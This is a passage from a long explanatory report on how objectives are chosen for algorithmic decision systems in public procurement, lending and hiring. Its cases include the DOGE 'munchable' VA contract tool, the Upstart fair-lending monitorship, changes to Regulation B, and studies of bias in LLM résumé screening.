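An IT director, whom Johnson and colleagues call Rebecca, abandoned a purchase when the vendor said that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". She could do so because her city required an AI review before any such purchase. In other cities, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

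Even when a city has information about a system, it may not know how to judge it. A privacy specialist said that her department did not know what accuracy, error rates or thresholds to accept, and she wanted someone with more technical knowledge to decide. Cities clearly need such people, but the city itself still has to weigh false positives against false negatives, preferably before a vendor offers it a default.

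### What vendors and agencies must write down

Some American state and local governments, working together as the GovAI Coalition, ask vendors to fill in a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about matters such as a system's data, testing and intended use. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 19 people who worked for vendors or public bodies. Agencies wanted to use the answers to assess risks, while vendors often saw the form as marketing or a low-risk formality. Many answers lacked the detail about design and testing that an agency would need, and the coalition mainly checks forms for completeness, not accuracy. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful for starting a conversation with a vendor.

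The European Union is phasing in AI Act rules that require some disclosure for high-risk systems, including many used in lending, hiring and public benefits. The provider is usually the vendor, or the deployer if it builds the system itself. The provider's technical documentation must explain the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise. The Act also relies heavily on a system's "intended purpose", the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

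This should make it harder for a vendor to leave the target variable vague. But the provider prepares the documentation for regulators, so a rejected applicant cannot normally read it. It may also omit choices that the deployer makes later. If Ana's lender had bought its model, the vendor would have to record that the model predicts arrears, but the lender might set the 0.10 cut-off itself. The Act also requires public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that score individuals, to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system.

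Canada puts the main duty on the department that uses the system. Under the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the senior official responsible for a programme must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before the system goes into use, and publish the results. In the assessment questionnaire, the department gives its reasons for automating the decision, such as reducing a backlog or lowering costs. The answers determine which of four impact levels the system is assigned, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. Residents can therefore read the department's stated reasons for wanting a system. But the department assesses its own project, and an official can answer "to improve the quality of decisions" without explaining what counts as a good decision.

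### An objective written in plain English

With a large language model, people can write an objective as ordinary instructions, without choosing a target variable or training a model. In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, wrote such instructions for a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. According to ProPublica, which obtained the code, Lavingia had no experience of government or health care and finished the first version on his second day. President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts.

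Lavingia called contracts that the VA could cancel "munchable". Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, includes the text of his instructions. They sorted contracts into levels:

| Level | Description | Munchable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse | No |
| 1 | Necessary consultants whom the VA could not replace with its own staff | No |
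| 2 and above | "Multiple layers removed from veterans care" | Yes |

Services that the VA's own employees could easily provide were also "munchable", as were diversity programmes. Lavingia did not explain how to count the layers between a service and a veteran, or how to determine what the VA's employees could take on.

The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. One was for internet service, which it classified as several layers removed from patient care. Another was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients. The model found none of that contract's basic details, so it classified the work as administrative and flagged it. It also misread many prices, valuing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. One cause of the errors was that the model was given only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about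 2,500 words.

Lavingia's instructions also affected how the model weighed the two kinds of error, but nobody could say by how much. When the benefits agency raises its fraud model's cut-off from 0.2 to 0.5, it can calculate how many more frauds it will miss. Lavingia instead asked the model to "be more aggressive about termination" for certain open-ended contracts. He listed exceptions, such as safety audits and fraud investigations, but the model still flagged many audit contracts.

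Lavingia also added clarifications based on past mistakes. ProPublica found that all of them dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than ones it had flagged wrongly. He thought a colleague at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. This suggests that the people refining the tool worried more about missing a possible cut than about flagging a service veterans needed.

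Lavingia said he would never recommend simply doing what his code suggested, and that people reviewed every contract before it was cancelled. The VA also said its staff carried out several reviews. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, but this does not show that the tool caused the cancellations. Still, Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, so his criteria influenced where they looked first.

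Because Lavingia published the code, this tool was in one respect more open than most systems that agencies buy. Anyone could read and criticise its criteria. Contractors did, and some wrote to him to ask how to keep their contracts.

### Giving affected people a vote

Some researchers have tried letting the people affected by a system help design it. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that feed people. The charity has to choose a recipient for each donation. A nearby organisation saves the volunteer time, but one farther away may serve a poorer neighbourhood.

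The researchers worked with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, when they had last received a donation and other factors. A program used these answers to model each person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and they chose whether the model or their own rules represented them better.

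When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a method called the Borda count. With n recipients, each model gives n − 1 points to its first choice, n − 2 to its second, and so on down to 0. Suppose five models rank a nearby church, a distant shelter and a school. Two rank the church first, the school second and the shelter third. Two have the opposite order. The fifth ranks the school first, the shelter second and the church third. The church gets 4 points, the shelter 5 and the school 6, so the school wins although only one model put it first. Using the Borda count is therefore a choice to settle disagreements in favour of options that most people find acceptable.

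In tests on past donations, the system sent more food to poorer areas than the charity's staff had, without making trips noticeably longer. Participants felt that their models represented their views, and the process helped the charity notice inconsistencies in its decisions.

Critics of participatory projects often say that participants rarely get to set the objective. An organisation decides what a system should do, then invites people to comment on the details. WeBuildAI gave participants more say, because they determined how to trade travel time against need. But the charity and the researchers had already decided that an algorithm should recommend recipients. Someone also had to decide how much each group's votes would count, and the votes of the charity's staff counted most.

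The charity and its participants also broadly shared a goal, which made it easier to give the participants a vote. CarCorp had much less reason to let borrowers help define a good lead, because the dealers were paying for the service. A tax agency could ask taxpayers how to choose whom to audit, but it could not reasonably let each group vote to exempt itself.

Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to involve the public while they are still deciding what to build or buy. They also propose "contestable design", in which a system displays the settings that involve value judgments so that people can question and change them. Johnson and colleagues found that some cities already require the council to approve every procurement contract, which gives residents a chance to object before the city commits. But software that an employee buys with a purchasing card may never reach the council.

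## Lending: default risk, profit and the search for fairer models

CarCorp's staff tried to predict which car buyers a dealer would finance. A company that lends its own money can choose among several objectives, and each favours different applicants.

| What the lender optimises | What its model predicts | Who tends to rank first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default | Whether the borrower will fail to repay | Safe borrowers, however little interest they pay |
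| Expected profit | Interest earned minus losses | People who pay a lot of interest and mostly repay |
| Customer lifetime value | Profit from this loan and later ones | People likely to keep borrowing |
| Response to an offer | Who will accept a loan | People who want credit, including those with few other options |

A lender can use more than one of these, for example by advertising to people who are likely to respond and then judging their applications by default risk.

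"Risk" can also include the chance of early repayment. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that the lending platform Upstart predicts how likely a borrower is to default and how likely she is to repay early, then combines the two into an estimate of cash flow. Suppose Kim and Leo each have a 5% chance of default, but Kim would repay a three-year loan in six months. A model that predicts only default would give them the same score, but a cash-flow model would score Leo higher because he would pay interest for longer.

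### Why a riskier borrower can be worth more

Take a loan of $100 for one year. If d is the probability of default, then

expected profit = (1 − d) × interest − d × loss.

Suppose the lender loses $60 on each default and recovers the rest.

| Default risk | Interest | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6 | 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 60 = $4.68 |
| 8% | $25 | 0.92 × 25 − 0.08 × 60 = $18.20 |

The second borrower is four times as likely to default, but their loan earns nearly four times as much, so a lender whose model assesses risk can still prefer the riskier borrower.

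This result comes from the difference in interest rates. At about 10.3% interest, the riskier loan would earn the same $4.68 as the safer one. Competitors might push the rate down towards that level, but only if they can identify the same borrower and she compares offers. The formula leaves out the costs of raising money, advertising and collecting debts, which may be higher for risky loans. It also leaves out any defaults caused by the 25% rate itself, but the default risk would have to reach about 24% before the riskier loan earned less than the safer one.

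Lenders answer that higher rates let them serve people they would otherwise refuse. The formula gives this some support, since at 6% interest the riskier borrower would bring in only $0.72, which might not cover the cost of handling her loan. In a letter to federal regulators, Upstart (2022) made a related argument about better prediction, describing its platform as improving access to affordable credit while reducing its bank partners' risks and costs.

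But in this example, the access argument supports a rate of about 10.3% plus any extra running costs, not necessarily 25%. It also doesn't show that the borrower is better off with the loan. Eight in every 100 people like her will default, and the formula includes only the lender's $60.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the lender's need about as well as the current one, with a smaller disparity between groups.

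The idea of searching for fairer models comes from the last step of the traditional disparate-impact test. If a model has an uneven effect, the lender has to prove that it serves a legitimate business need. Even then, the person suing can win by proving that an alternative with a less uneven effect would still serve that need.

Upstart gave outsiders an unusual chance to run such a search on a working model. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart's use of education data penalised people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this but reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, for the law firm Relman Colfax to act as an independent monitor.

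Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges it classed as minority-serving had the same average as the rest. A minority-serving college whose graduates earned 10% more than the average for such colleges would then count as 10% above the average for all colleges.

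Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single input was a proxy for race. But Upstart approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, which was the monitor's threshold for seeking an alternative. For example, if a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, the ratio is 88%.

The monitor's team retrained the core of the model many times with different inputs and settings. Most versions lost too much accuracy or did not improve the ratio. The team concentrated on two, Model 2 and Model 4, which the table compares with Upstart's existing model.

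| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, in points on Upstart's own measure | +4.8 | +15.3 |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Annual rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

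Banks and investors would lose profit directly, but Upstart would earn more because it collects a fee for each accepted loan, at least until disappointed investors took their money elsewhere. Whether Model 2 serves "the lender's need" therefore depends partly on whether that means the need of Upstart or of the banks and investors.

The profit figures may overstate the loss, because the team calculated them by assuming that the existing model was right whenever an alternative disagreed with it. In a separate check on borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults. Some of the people the models would reject would probably have repaid, and the calculation leaves out the profit from lending to them.

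The monitor also asked whether Model 2 would harm borrowers by approving more people who could not repay. Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the existing model did. This suggests that much of its extra error came from predicting who would repay early, which matters to investors but does not endanger borrowers. Model 4 missed more of the people who defaulted, but it was also less likely to label people as defaulters when they went on to repay.

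### How close is "about as well"?

To decide how much accuracy Upstart could reasonably give up, the monitor looked at how much the existing model's performance already varied. Like the researchers in the Kenyan cash trial, the team tested each fifth of its data with a model trained on the rest. The average error had a standard error of 10 points, so on similar new data the average had about a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the reported figure and a 95% chance of falling within 20.

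The monitor accepted only alternatives within the 10-point range, so Model 2 qualified and Model 4 did not. Both would have qualified under the 20-point range. The monitor chose the narrower range because Upstart would have weaker arguments against a model within it.

Upstart preferred to test both models on the same parts of the data and measure the difference directly. Suppose the existing model's errors on five parts are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on every part. Upstart would correctly conclude that the alternative is less accurate, because the gap is consistent. The monitor would reply that Upstart already tolerates much larger variation in its existing model's error, so 5 points may make no practical difference.

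An experiment with older loans gave the monitor some support. One alternative was 8.9 points worse than its baseline on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. It outperformed the baseline on two of five parts of the later data. However, the team had used information from the later loans to decide which inputs to remove, so this was not a clean test of prediction.

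Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is more accurate than another, but it cannot determine how much accuracy is worth giving up to approve more Black applicants. The monitor's method does not really determine that either. If the team had used 15 test results instead of five, its range would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5. Upstart would then have had to accept only smaller losses of accuracy, simply because the measurement was more precise, although a refusal would matter just as much to the applicant.

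Some lenders set in advance the largest loss of accuracy they will accept for a fairer model, such as a 5% fall in a standard measure. Upstart argued that it could not accept such a limit because it depends on outside lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. But Upstart told the monitor that it typically updates its model only for an improvement of at least 1 point, to justify the cost of the update. It therefore already treats some differences in accuracy as too small to act on.

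Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the others but rejected this recommendation as an unacceptable threat to accuracy. Relman Colfax warned that if an alternative model must perform exactly as well as the existing one, lenders will rarely if ever adopt one, and their testing may become "window-dressing". Developers have already tuned the existing model to the chosen measure, so alternatives tend to score slightly worse on it.

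This is a strong argument for tolerating some loss, but it does not establish how much. Someone has to weigh investors' returns against applicants' access to credit. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might demand equal measured accuracy, and did not rule out that another might require a larger loss. Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2.

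The 0.90 trigger for starting a search is a similar judgment. Upstart adopted it but, citing operating costs, planned to use its newest technique for reducing such disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80. Under that policy, a lender with a ratio of 0.88 would use an older method. A good ratio can also be misleading if marketing has already discouraged or screened out people the lender would refuse, because those people never apply.

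### Profit over more than one loan

The Upstart figures show the trade-off at a single moment, but a loan can change how creditworthy someone is later. Suppose Mona has a 70% chance of repaying a $100 loan at 25% interest, and the lender loses $60 if she defaults. The lender expects to lose $0.50, so it refuses her. But if repaying would raise her chance of repaying the next loan to 80%, the lender would expect to earn $8 on that second loan. She has a 70% chance of reaching it, which makes it worth $5.60 when the lender decides on the first. Lending to her is therefore profitable over two loans, provided the lender refuses her the second if she defaults on the first.

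Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, studied this effect across groups. They imagined a lender that minimises

(1 − λ) × its own loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ is the weight it gives to fairness. On the original data, a higher λ costs the lender money. The researchers then let repayments raise people's scores and defaults lower them, and applied each policy to the population that resulted.

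In simulations using FICO credit score data, when the lender counted costs only on the loans it made, policies with a small weight λ did worse than a policy with a larger λ on either the lender's loss or fairness, and no better on the other. The smallest λ that avoided this problem was larger when repayments raised scores more relative to how much defaults lowered them.

Whether the fairer policy is more profitable depends on what "fair" means. If the lender aims to improve the worse-off group's position, it never has to accept fewer people from the other group. The fairer policy is then more profitable if disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point cost it less in future when it accepts them than when it refuses them. If the lender aims to equalise the groups, it may refuse more people from the better-off group, so for the policy to be more profitable, its gains on one group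 must also exceed its losses on the other.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found that accuracy can be a misleading objective. A lender that measures itself by correct predictions can seem to be improving when its borrowers have become worse off, because someone whose finances have collapsed is easier to classify than someone on the borderline.

A lender would need to be cautious about relying on these results. The comparison measures losses only in the later population, so the lender would have to count its losses on the first round of loans separately. Mona might also take her second loan from a competitor. Finally, the model gives each group its own cut-off. American lenders generally may not use race in a credit model, so they would have to seek the same gains another way.

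### A model that copied earlier loan officers

Massachusetts took a different approach in a case against Earnest, a student loan company, objecting to specific inputs and a lack of testing. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that Earnest had agreed to pay $2.5 million. Earnest denied the allegations and did not admit breaking the law.

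The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that until September 2017 the company's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college. Two people with the same income and debts could therefore get different scores because of how other students from their colleges had repaid. The Attorney General alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones.

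Earnest's staff had chosen the inputs and weights in that model by hand. Until 2018, loan officers could also override its recommendations, for example to offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance them. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. To that extent, the model's target was Earnest's past decisions rather than whether borrowers repaid, so even high accuracy would not show whether those decisions were good.

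Applicants had little chance of discovering this. Employees had to choose the reason for a refusal from a menu that sometimes left out education variables the models used, so some applicants received the wrong reason.

Earnest agreed to stop using college default rates and school rankings, and to test its models every year for compliance with fair lending law. It also agreed to keep records that link each prediction to the decision and, for loans it made, to the repayment history. The settlement requires compliance with federal and state lending law, and the federal law has since become weaker. The settlement does not specify how much accuracy Earnest should give up to reduce the disparity.

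### Federal rules in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the official summary of the April 2026 rule that removed the "effects test", describes the changes as clarifying the obligations the Act imposes. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the Act is about 50 years old and that this is the first time the bureau has taken the position that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims.

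The bureau relies on the Act's wording, arguing that "on the basis of" does not refer to an action's effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). It also points out that the Supreme Court has not held that every antidiscrimination law allows disparate-impact claims, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026).

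Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) objects that the change guts the bureau's fair lending enforcement, which once included an initiative against mortgage discrimination in minority neighbourhoods.

Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the use of an input that works mainly as a substitute for race. The monitor found unequal approval rates at Upstart but no such input. Under the new Regulation B, a disparity of that kind no longer requires a lender to look for a fairer model.

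The rule also limits another remedy, the "special purpose credit program", which lets lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups. During the monitorship, Upstart proposed a version that would have offered lower rates to applicants identified by neighbourhood, but the other parties declined to endorse it. The rule now bars for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics to decide who can join such programmes, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Whether Upstart's version would be allowed may depend on its details.

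Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that the courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. The October lawsuit that Rouzer describes, brought by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association, is in the federal district court in Massachusetts. It was the second challenge to the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, to which the Supreme Court applied the disparate-impact doctrine in 2015, and the new Regulation B does not change that law.

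States can impose their own rules, though lenders are contesting those too. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down a New Jersey disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The objection has some force against searches like the one at Upstart, because the monitor compared approval rates by race to choose between models. But Model 2 would not have used an applicant's race to decide on her loan, and a lender that never compares approval rates by race cannot know whether an equally profitable model would refuse fewer Black applicants.

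## Hiring: what counts as a good candidate

Like a lender, an employer sees results only for the people it accepts. But a lender can check whether a borrower repaid, while much of what an employer knows about its staff comes from their managers' opinions. Anyone who builds a hiring model has to choose among imperfect targets.

| Target | What it rewards | Whose judgment it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to past hires | A background like that of existing staff | Whoever hired them |
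| Recruiters' choices | A résumé that appeals to recruiters | The recruiters who screen applications |
| Performance ratings | Work that managers notice and like | Managers |
| Sales | Selling a lot, with whatever customers the firm assigns | Customers, and the managers who assign them |
| Length of stay | Not leaving or getting fired | Workers deciding whether to leave, and managers deciding whom to fire |

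Amazon abandoned a résumé tool that penalised the word "women's", as in "women's crew team". Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) cite that case in *Hiring as Exploration*, along with an audit of another résumé model, which found that the two strongest factors in a candidate's favour were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Such details may well have distinguished past hires from other applicants without making anyone better at the job.

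Recruiters' choices are convenient for training a hiring model because every application supplies an example. Some developers instead train the model to predict who will be hired, but count everyone who never got an interview as a failure. Li and colleagues avoid both methods because both confuse a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. They also cite a study of software hiring in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, so a model trained on such choices would reproduce hasty judgments.

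Sales and length of stay partly measure how the firm treats people, though they look more objective. A salesperson with a rich territory sells more than an equally good colleague with a poor one. If women leave a department because its manager bullies them, a model that predicts length of stay may give the next woman who applies a lower score. Hiring for length of stay also favours people who stay because they have nowhere else to go, which suits an employer that wants to save on recruitment.

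### A model that takes chances on unfamiliar candidates

Li and colleagues used a different target, whether a candidate would be hired if interviewed. They had records of 88,666 applications to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire. Since interviews take skilled employees away from other work, the company had a commercial reason to want more hires per interview.

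The team compared the recruiters with two models. The standard one estimates each applicant's chance of being hired from past interviews, and picks the highest. The exploring model adds a bonus for being unlike the people in its data:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × unfamiliarity.

The bonus exists because interviewing an unfamiliar kind of candidate produces information that improves later choices. A firm that only picks candidates who resemble its past successes may never find out that it was wrong about the others.

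Suppose a model knows only what applicants studied, and that 100 of the firm's 1,000 past interviewees studied theatre and the rest studied mathematics. Nina, a mathematician, has an estimated 25% chance of being hired, and Omar, a theatre graduate, has 15%. With one yes-or-no characteristic, unfamiliarity is

|x − m| / √(n × m × (1 − m)),

where x is 1 for a theatre graduate and 0 for a mathematician, m is the share of past interviewees who studied theatre, and n is the number of past interviewees. Omar's bonus is 0.19 and Nina's is 0.02, so Omar ranks first by 0.34 to 0.27. If the firm had interviewed 10,000 people in the same proportions and its estimates had not changed, the bonuses would shrink to 0.06 and 0.01. Nina would then rank first by 0.26 to 0.21. Omar's advantage lasts only while the firm knows little about theatre graduates, unless they turn out to do well.

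Both models started with the results of interviews from 2016 and 2017. The team then applied the models to the 39,947 later applications, choosing as many people as the recruiters had and updating the models after every 100 applicants.

| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
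| Estimated hires per 100 interviews | 10 | 32 | 27 |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The standard model chose less than half as many of them as the recruiters did, while the exploring model chose more than twice as many. Both models appeared to find far more people the company would hire.

### How sure the gain in hires is

Nobody knows how an interview would have gone for someone who never had one, so the team estimated the hires in the table from the results of similar people whom the company did interview. If theatre graduates made up 10% of the recruiters' picks and 30% of a model's, for example, each theatre graduate's result would count three times. This works only if recruiters did not spot weaknesses that the data left out. That assumption is plausible here, since they never met the applicants and saw mostly the same standardised information.

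The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. The strict recruiters did not pick stronger candidates, though they should have if recruiters had been good at spotting hidden weaknesses.

Random assignment also allowed a more direct test on borderline applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. The company hired an estimated 8.5% of the borderline applicants whom the exploring model scored in its top half and 6.3% of those in its bottom half. For the standard model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both differences favour the models, but the margins of error are wide enough that either could be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that the standard model would reduce the number of Black and Hispanic interviewees. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 4.5% of its high-scoring borderline applicants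 and 13.9% of its low-scoring ones.

The models also do better in a simpler comparison. The team ranked the people who had been interviewed, once by the exploring model's score and once by how likely recruiters were to choose them. The company hired 16.6% of those who were in the top half of only the model's ranking, and 6.3% of those who were in the top half of only the recruiters' ranking. Recruiters were therefore probably leaving good candidates out, even if the true gain is smaller than the jump from 10 hires to 27.

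### Good at getting hired, or good at the job

Li and colleagues count a candidate as good if interviewers want her and she accepts the job. The models can therefore correct recruiters' mistakes, but they copy interviewers' mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that managers' biases may affect both hiring decisions and performance reviews, and they present their results as improvements by the company's own standards.

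The target also favors candidates who are likely to accept an offer. The contrast between the models remained when the team predicted job offers instead, whether or not the candidate accepted. The Black and Hispanic share was under 2% with the standard model and about 15% with the exploring one.

The data give little support to one defence the company might offer, that its recruiters were looking for people who would excel once hired, even if few of them got through the interviews. Among 180 employees with mid-year ratings, those whom recruiters had been most likely to choose were less likely to get the top rating. The models' scores had positive or negligible links with ratings and promotions. But these employees were a small group who had already passed every stage, so their results cannot establish which applicants would have performed best. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in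 the training data had performance ratings, too few to train a good model to predict them.

### What happens without data on race

The main version of both models used applicants' race, ethnicity and gender, which would expose an American employer to a claim of disparate treatment. So the team also ran the exploring model without this information. The Black and Hispanic share of its picks fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share and close to these groups' share of applicants. The estimated hiring rate fell only a little.

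Asian applicants' share of interviews rose from 43% to 63% when the model no longer had information about race. In the main version, being Asian had reduced an applicant's bonus because most applicants were Asian. Without that information, many of the same people counted as unusual because of their education or work history. Who counts as "unfamiliar" therefore depends on which characteristics the developer includes, and here that choice moved a fifth of the interviews to different people.

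The team also tried a quota that required the standard model to select each group in proportion to its share of applicants. Only about 10% of those selected would have been hired, no better than the recruiters' rate. The quota applied to every 100 applicants, so the model had to pick about one Black or Hispanic person each time, however strong or weak that group of applicants was. A quota over a longer period might do better, although Li and colleagues think any firm that hires continuously would face some version of the problem.

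These results all come from past records. The models could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also chosen to interview, and neither model visibly improved over the 16 months. An employer would need a live trial to find out how much exploring worsens its selections at first and how soon it improves them.

### Adverts that reach men more cheaply

Even an exploring model can choose only among people who applied, many of whom did so because a platform showed them an advert. Suppose showing a job advert costs one cent for a man and two cents for a woman, because shops also compete to reach women. A $100 budget buys 10,000 views if the platform shows the advert only to men, and about 6,700 if it shows it to men and women equally. A platform that maximises the advertiser's views will favour men, although neither the platform nor the employer has asked for that.

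Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found this effect in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), a test of an advert for careers in science and technology that ran in 191 countries. They asked for it to reach men and women alike, but fewer women saw it because other advertisers were paying more to reach young women. Women who saw the advert were more likely than men to click on it, so lack of interest was not the reason.

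Price is only part of the explanation, because platforms also predict who will respond to an advert. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook adverts for different jobs with the same budget and target audience. The audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, and 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs. As in lending, a later check of the employer's model would miss the people who never applied.

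In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department and agreed to build a system that brings the mix of people who see a housing advert closer to the mix eligible to see it. When it launched the system in 2023, Meta said it would extend it to job and credit adverts. The system adds a second objective to the delivery of these adverts, and a platform may have to give up some cheap views to meet it. It adjusts delivery only within the audience the advertiser selected, so it does not help people the advertiser left out.

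### When the objective is a prompt

An employer can also write its objective in plain English, as Lavingia did at the VA, by giving a language model a job description and a prompt asking it to screen résumés. If the prompt is "Find the strongest candidates," the model's training determines what "strongest" means.

Small additions to a prompt can change how a language model treats candidates of different races and genders. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave language models résumés that differed in the race or gender the candidate's details suggested. Simple instructions against discrimination seemed to work in artificial tests. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%,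 favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. This is the reverse of what people might expect from Amazon's tool. If an employer tests only a plain prompt, the results may not hold once it adds text from its careers page.

Language models can also favor résumés for a quality no employer asked for. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) that models tended to prefer résumés they had written themselves. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Both experiments used models available in 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer ones. An employer could repeat either test with the model and prompt it plans to use.

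### Mobley v. Workday

If a hiring tool ranks people unfairly, the employer can blame the vendor's software, and the vendor can blame the employer's settings. An American court is now considering who is responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with depression and anxiety, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Mobley alleges that he was rejected at the screening stage for more than 100 jobs he was qualified to do. Some rejections came outside business hours or within an hour of his application.

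Those times suggest that software rejected him, but they don't show why. An employer's own rule, such as a required licence, could produce an instant rejection as easily as a model that ranks older people lower.

Workday replied that it only supplied software to employers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024, then let much of the second go ahead that July. She rejected the claims of intentional discrimination and the theory that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed the disparate-impact claims on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, she relied on allegations that employers had handed over traditional hiring functions, including rejecting applicants, and that the software did more than apply their criteria "in a rote way".

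Who set the objective depends on how the software screens candidates. If it rejects everyone without a nursing licence because the hospital requires one, the hospital chose the criterion. But when the vendor's model estimates how well a nurse's experience matches the post, the vendor has chosen at least part of what counts as a good nurse.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which people must opt into. The bar at that stage is low, and she found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged one common policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. When Workday suggested that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, Lin answered that "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice",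 according to HR Dive, a trade publication.

Lin strengthened the case against vendors in June 2026, when she ruled on claims under California's employment discrimination law. She rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were, and held that a company in Workday's position is directly responsible for its own part in hiring, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She also let people outside California rely on that law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in the state. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a separate ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

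These rulings make it harder for a vendor to escape a lawsuit simply by saying that its customers make the decisions. They do not establish that Workday's tools discriminated, and a vendor's liability for its own conduct does not cancel an employer's.

### Who has the evidence

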